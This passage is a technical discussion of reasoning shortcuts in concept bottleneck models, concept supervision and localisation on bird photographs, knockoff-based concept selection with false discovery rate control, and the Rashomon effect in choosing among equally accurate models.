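A model that fits the labels as well as possible must then have the intended concepts and rule. The last condition is the hardest to meet. When the digits run only from 0 to 4, the odd-or-even task has 64 shortcuts if the correct rule is given, and about 100,000 if the model has to learn the rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a given set of logical constraints allows shortcuts, and how much computation it takes to find out.

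The first two conditions can also fail for bird photographs. If a branch hides the wings, the photograph doesn't determine their pattern. Two species may also share every concept on the list.

The experiments followed the theory closely. The table shows F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels. The last column shows the learned rule's score when it is given the true concepts.

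| Task | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits (no shortcuts) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Even a model that was given the correct rule for the odd-or-even task scored only 0.43 on concepts, although it scored 0.99 on labels. A short mask over such concepts could be sufficient and minimal for the model even if the concept names did not reliably describe the image.

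### Concept labels and examples that separate concepts

Labeling the concepts is the obvious remedy. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with the training data that had no even–odd pairs. They also tried training the rule directly on true concepts. The table shows the F1 scores for the labels.

| Concept labels | Direct training of the rule | Familiar pairs | Even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
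| none | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Neither kind of supervision was enough on its own. Concept labels fix what "barred wings" and "hooked beak" mean, but if the two always occur together, the rule can still use either one. Methods without extra labels, such as making the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not improve the concepts or the rule, though one of them, contrastive training, stopped the model from merging different digits into one concept.

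A few labels may be enough when each concept has a typical appearance. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labeled image per digit, so only the assignment that matches these images is correct. Beaks vary more with species and pose, so bird concepts would probably need more examples.

The labels also have to describe the individual photograph. In 2024, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* showed that correlations between concepts can lead a model to predict a concept from the wrong part of an image, and that more varied training data partly helped. Saralajew and colleagues have since used CUB to test the effect of the labels, with a network that computes each concept score from one small patch.

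When every photograph of a species had the same labels, the network often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. The patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The patch was still in the right place less than 10% of the time for tail and leg concepts, and the accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 43% to 25%. A model from this experiment that appears to use "barred wings" may therefore be using the head.

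We need birds with one feature but not the other, labeled by species, to find out which concept the rule should use. A few such examples help but may not remove the wrong models from the Rashomon set. If the wing and beak concepts differ in 1% of the photographs, a classifier that uses the wrong one loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, which is within the tolerance of 0.03. Measuring accuracy separately on the photographs where the concepts differ would expose the mistake.

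### Agreement across retrained models

Researchers can also retrain a model several times and trust only the concepts that it selects every time. This removes choices that depend on the random seed, but the same mistake can appear in every run. In the odd-or-even experiment, one method that learned its own rule had a label score of 0.99 and a concept score of 0.07, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 between runs. It merged the digits into a few concepts every time, because a shortcut is easier to learn than ten digits.

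Instability is also hard to interpret. If half the runs select the wing and the other half the beak, a rule that keeps only stable concepts would drop both. One would have to compare the runs to see whether the two concepts substitute for each other, as with alternative sets of concepts within one classifier.

### Selecting concepts with knockoffs

*Model-X knockoffs* limit how many of the selected concepts are irrelevant on average. Here a concept counts as irrelevant if it provides no information about the label once all the other concepts are known. For each concept xⱼ, the method creates an artificial copy, its *knockoff*, with two properties:

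- Swapping any group of concepts with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged.
- The knockoffs provide no information about the label beyond what the real concepts already provide.

A lasso then predicts the label from the concepts and their knockoffs together. If bⱼ is the weight of the concept and b̃ⱼ the weight of its knockoff, the method computes

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

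An irrelevant concept and its knockoff are interchangeable, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues use this to estimate the number of false selections. If one irrelevant concept has a large negative W, we should expect about one other to have an equally large positive W. The method selects every concept with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold for which

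(1 + number of concepts with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

The *false discovery rate*, the expected share of irrelevant concepts among those selected, is then at most q. If q is 0.1 and 20 concepts are above the threshold, at most one may be below the negative of the threshold, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. Even if none are below the negative, at least ten must be above the threshold, since 1/10 = 0.1, so the method selects either at least ten concepts or none. Selecting only five requires q to be at least 0.2.

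Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, used knockoffs to select from concepts that a neural network had learned. They trained the network on one part of the data and selected concepts on another. In tests where they chose which concepts were relevant, knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the target of 10%, while an ordinary L1 penalty usually did not.

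With real labels, the method selected more than 80% of the concepts, because nearly every learned score contained some information about the label. To get shorter lists, Xu and colleagues had to add an L1 penalty while the network was learning its concepts. With this penalty, the method no longer selected concepts for color and brightness on colored handwritten digits, which are unrelated to the digit's identity.

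The guarantee covers a whole task, not the mask for one photograph. It applies to the scores, not to their names, so a "barred wings" score that responds to the head can pass. It also assumes the knockoffs have the right distribution, which researchers usually have to estimate.

### What correlation costs

Strong correlation between concepts makes knockoffs much less able to find the relevant ones. Suppose the scores for wing and beak are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If we treat both concepts alike, the correlation between each concept and its own knockoff is at least max(0, 2ρ − 1). This lower bound is 0.8 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.98 for ρ = 0.99. The lasso can then hardly distinguish a concept from its knockoff, so W stays close to zero.

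If the wing and beak concepts are identical, both count as irrelevant, because neither adds anything once the other is known. The method correctly selects neither, although together they may determine the species. To test whether either matters, we would first have to merge them into one concept.

Making each knockoff as different as possible from its own concept can cause another problem. In the example with ρ = 0.9, if the scores average zero, wing plus its knockoff always equals beak plus its knockoff. The lasso can therefore reconstruct the wing score exactly from the beak score and the two knockoffs. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, proved that this standard construction can be powerless even in very easy problems. They instead build knockoffs that make such reconstruction as hard as possible. In simulations with correlated features,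 their knockoffs often found far more of the relevant features than the standard ones did, and were never more than slightly worse. Their method can't separate concepts that are always identical, because the data contain no information to distinguish them.

### One explanation or a choice of models

Disagreement between equally accurate models matters more when an explanation is meant to describe the data than when it is meant to describe one model. If a bank explains its own model, another equally accurate model doesn't make that explanation wrong, though it shows that the bank could have used different criteria. But a mask from one model is weak evidence about which features distinguish two species, because retraining might select different features. Breiman made this argument in 2001 against statisticians who interpreted a well-fitting model as a description of nature. Rudin (2025), in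 *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, agrees on this point and recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on a single model.

Rudin also sees an advantage in having many good models, because some are likely to be simple. She argues that a large Rashomon set contains neighborhoods of similar functions, and a complex function often has a simpler one close to it. For example, a smooth curve may fit noisy data about as well as a wiggly one. The argument applies mainly to problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. Rudin counts image recognition among the problems with little noise, so the argument gives less reason to expect a simple, accurate classifier for birds.

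Experts can also choose among models for other reasons. One of Feng's models used "jungle" as evidence when recognizing deer, while another of similar accuracy put less weight on it, so a zoologist could choose the second. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the ten models had similar accuracy, but a measure of unequal treatment between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. A developer could choose a fairer model without losing much accuracy.

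This freedom also lets a developer choose a model because its explanation looks good. A company could train ten models and publish only the one whose list of concepts leaves out a sensitive one. Feng and colleagues recommend setting the selection criteria in advance, applying them to separate data, and reporting all the models alongside the chosen one. The chosen model must also be the one people use, since its concepts don't explain the decisions of the other nine.
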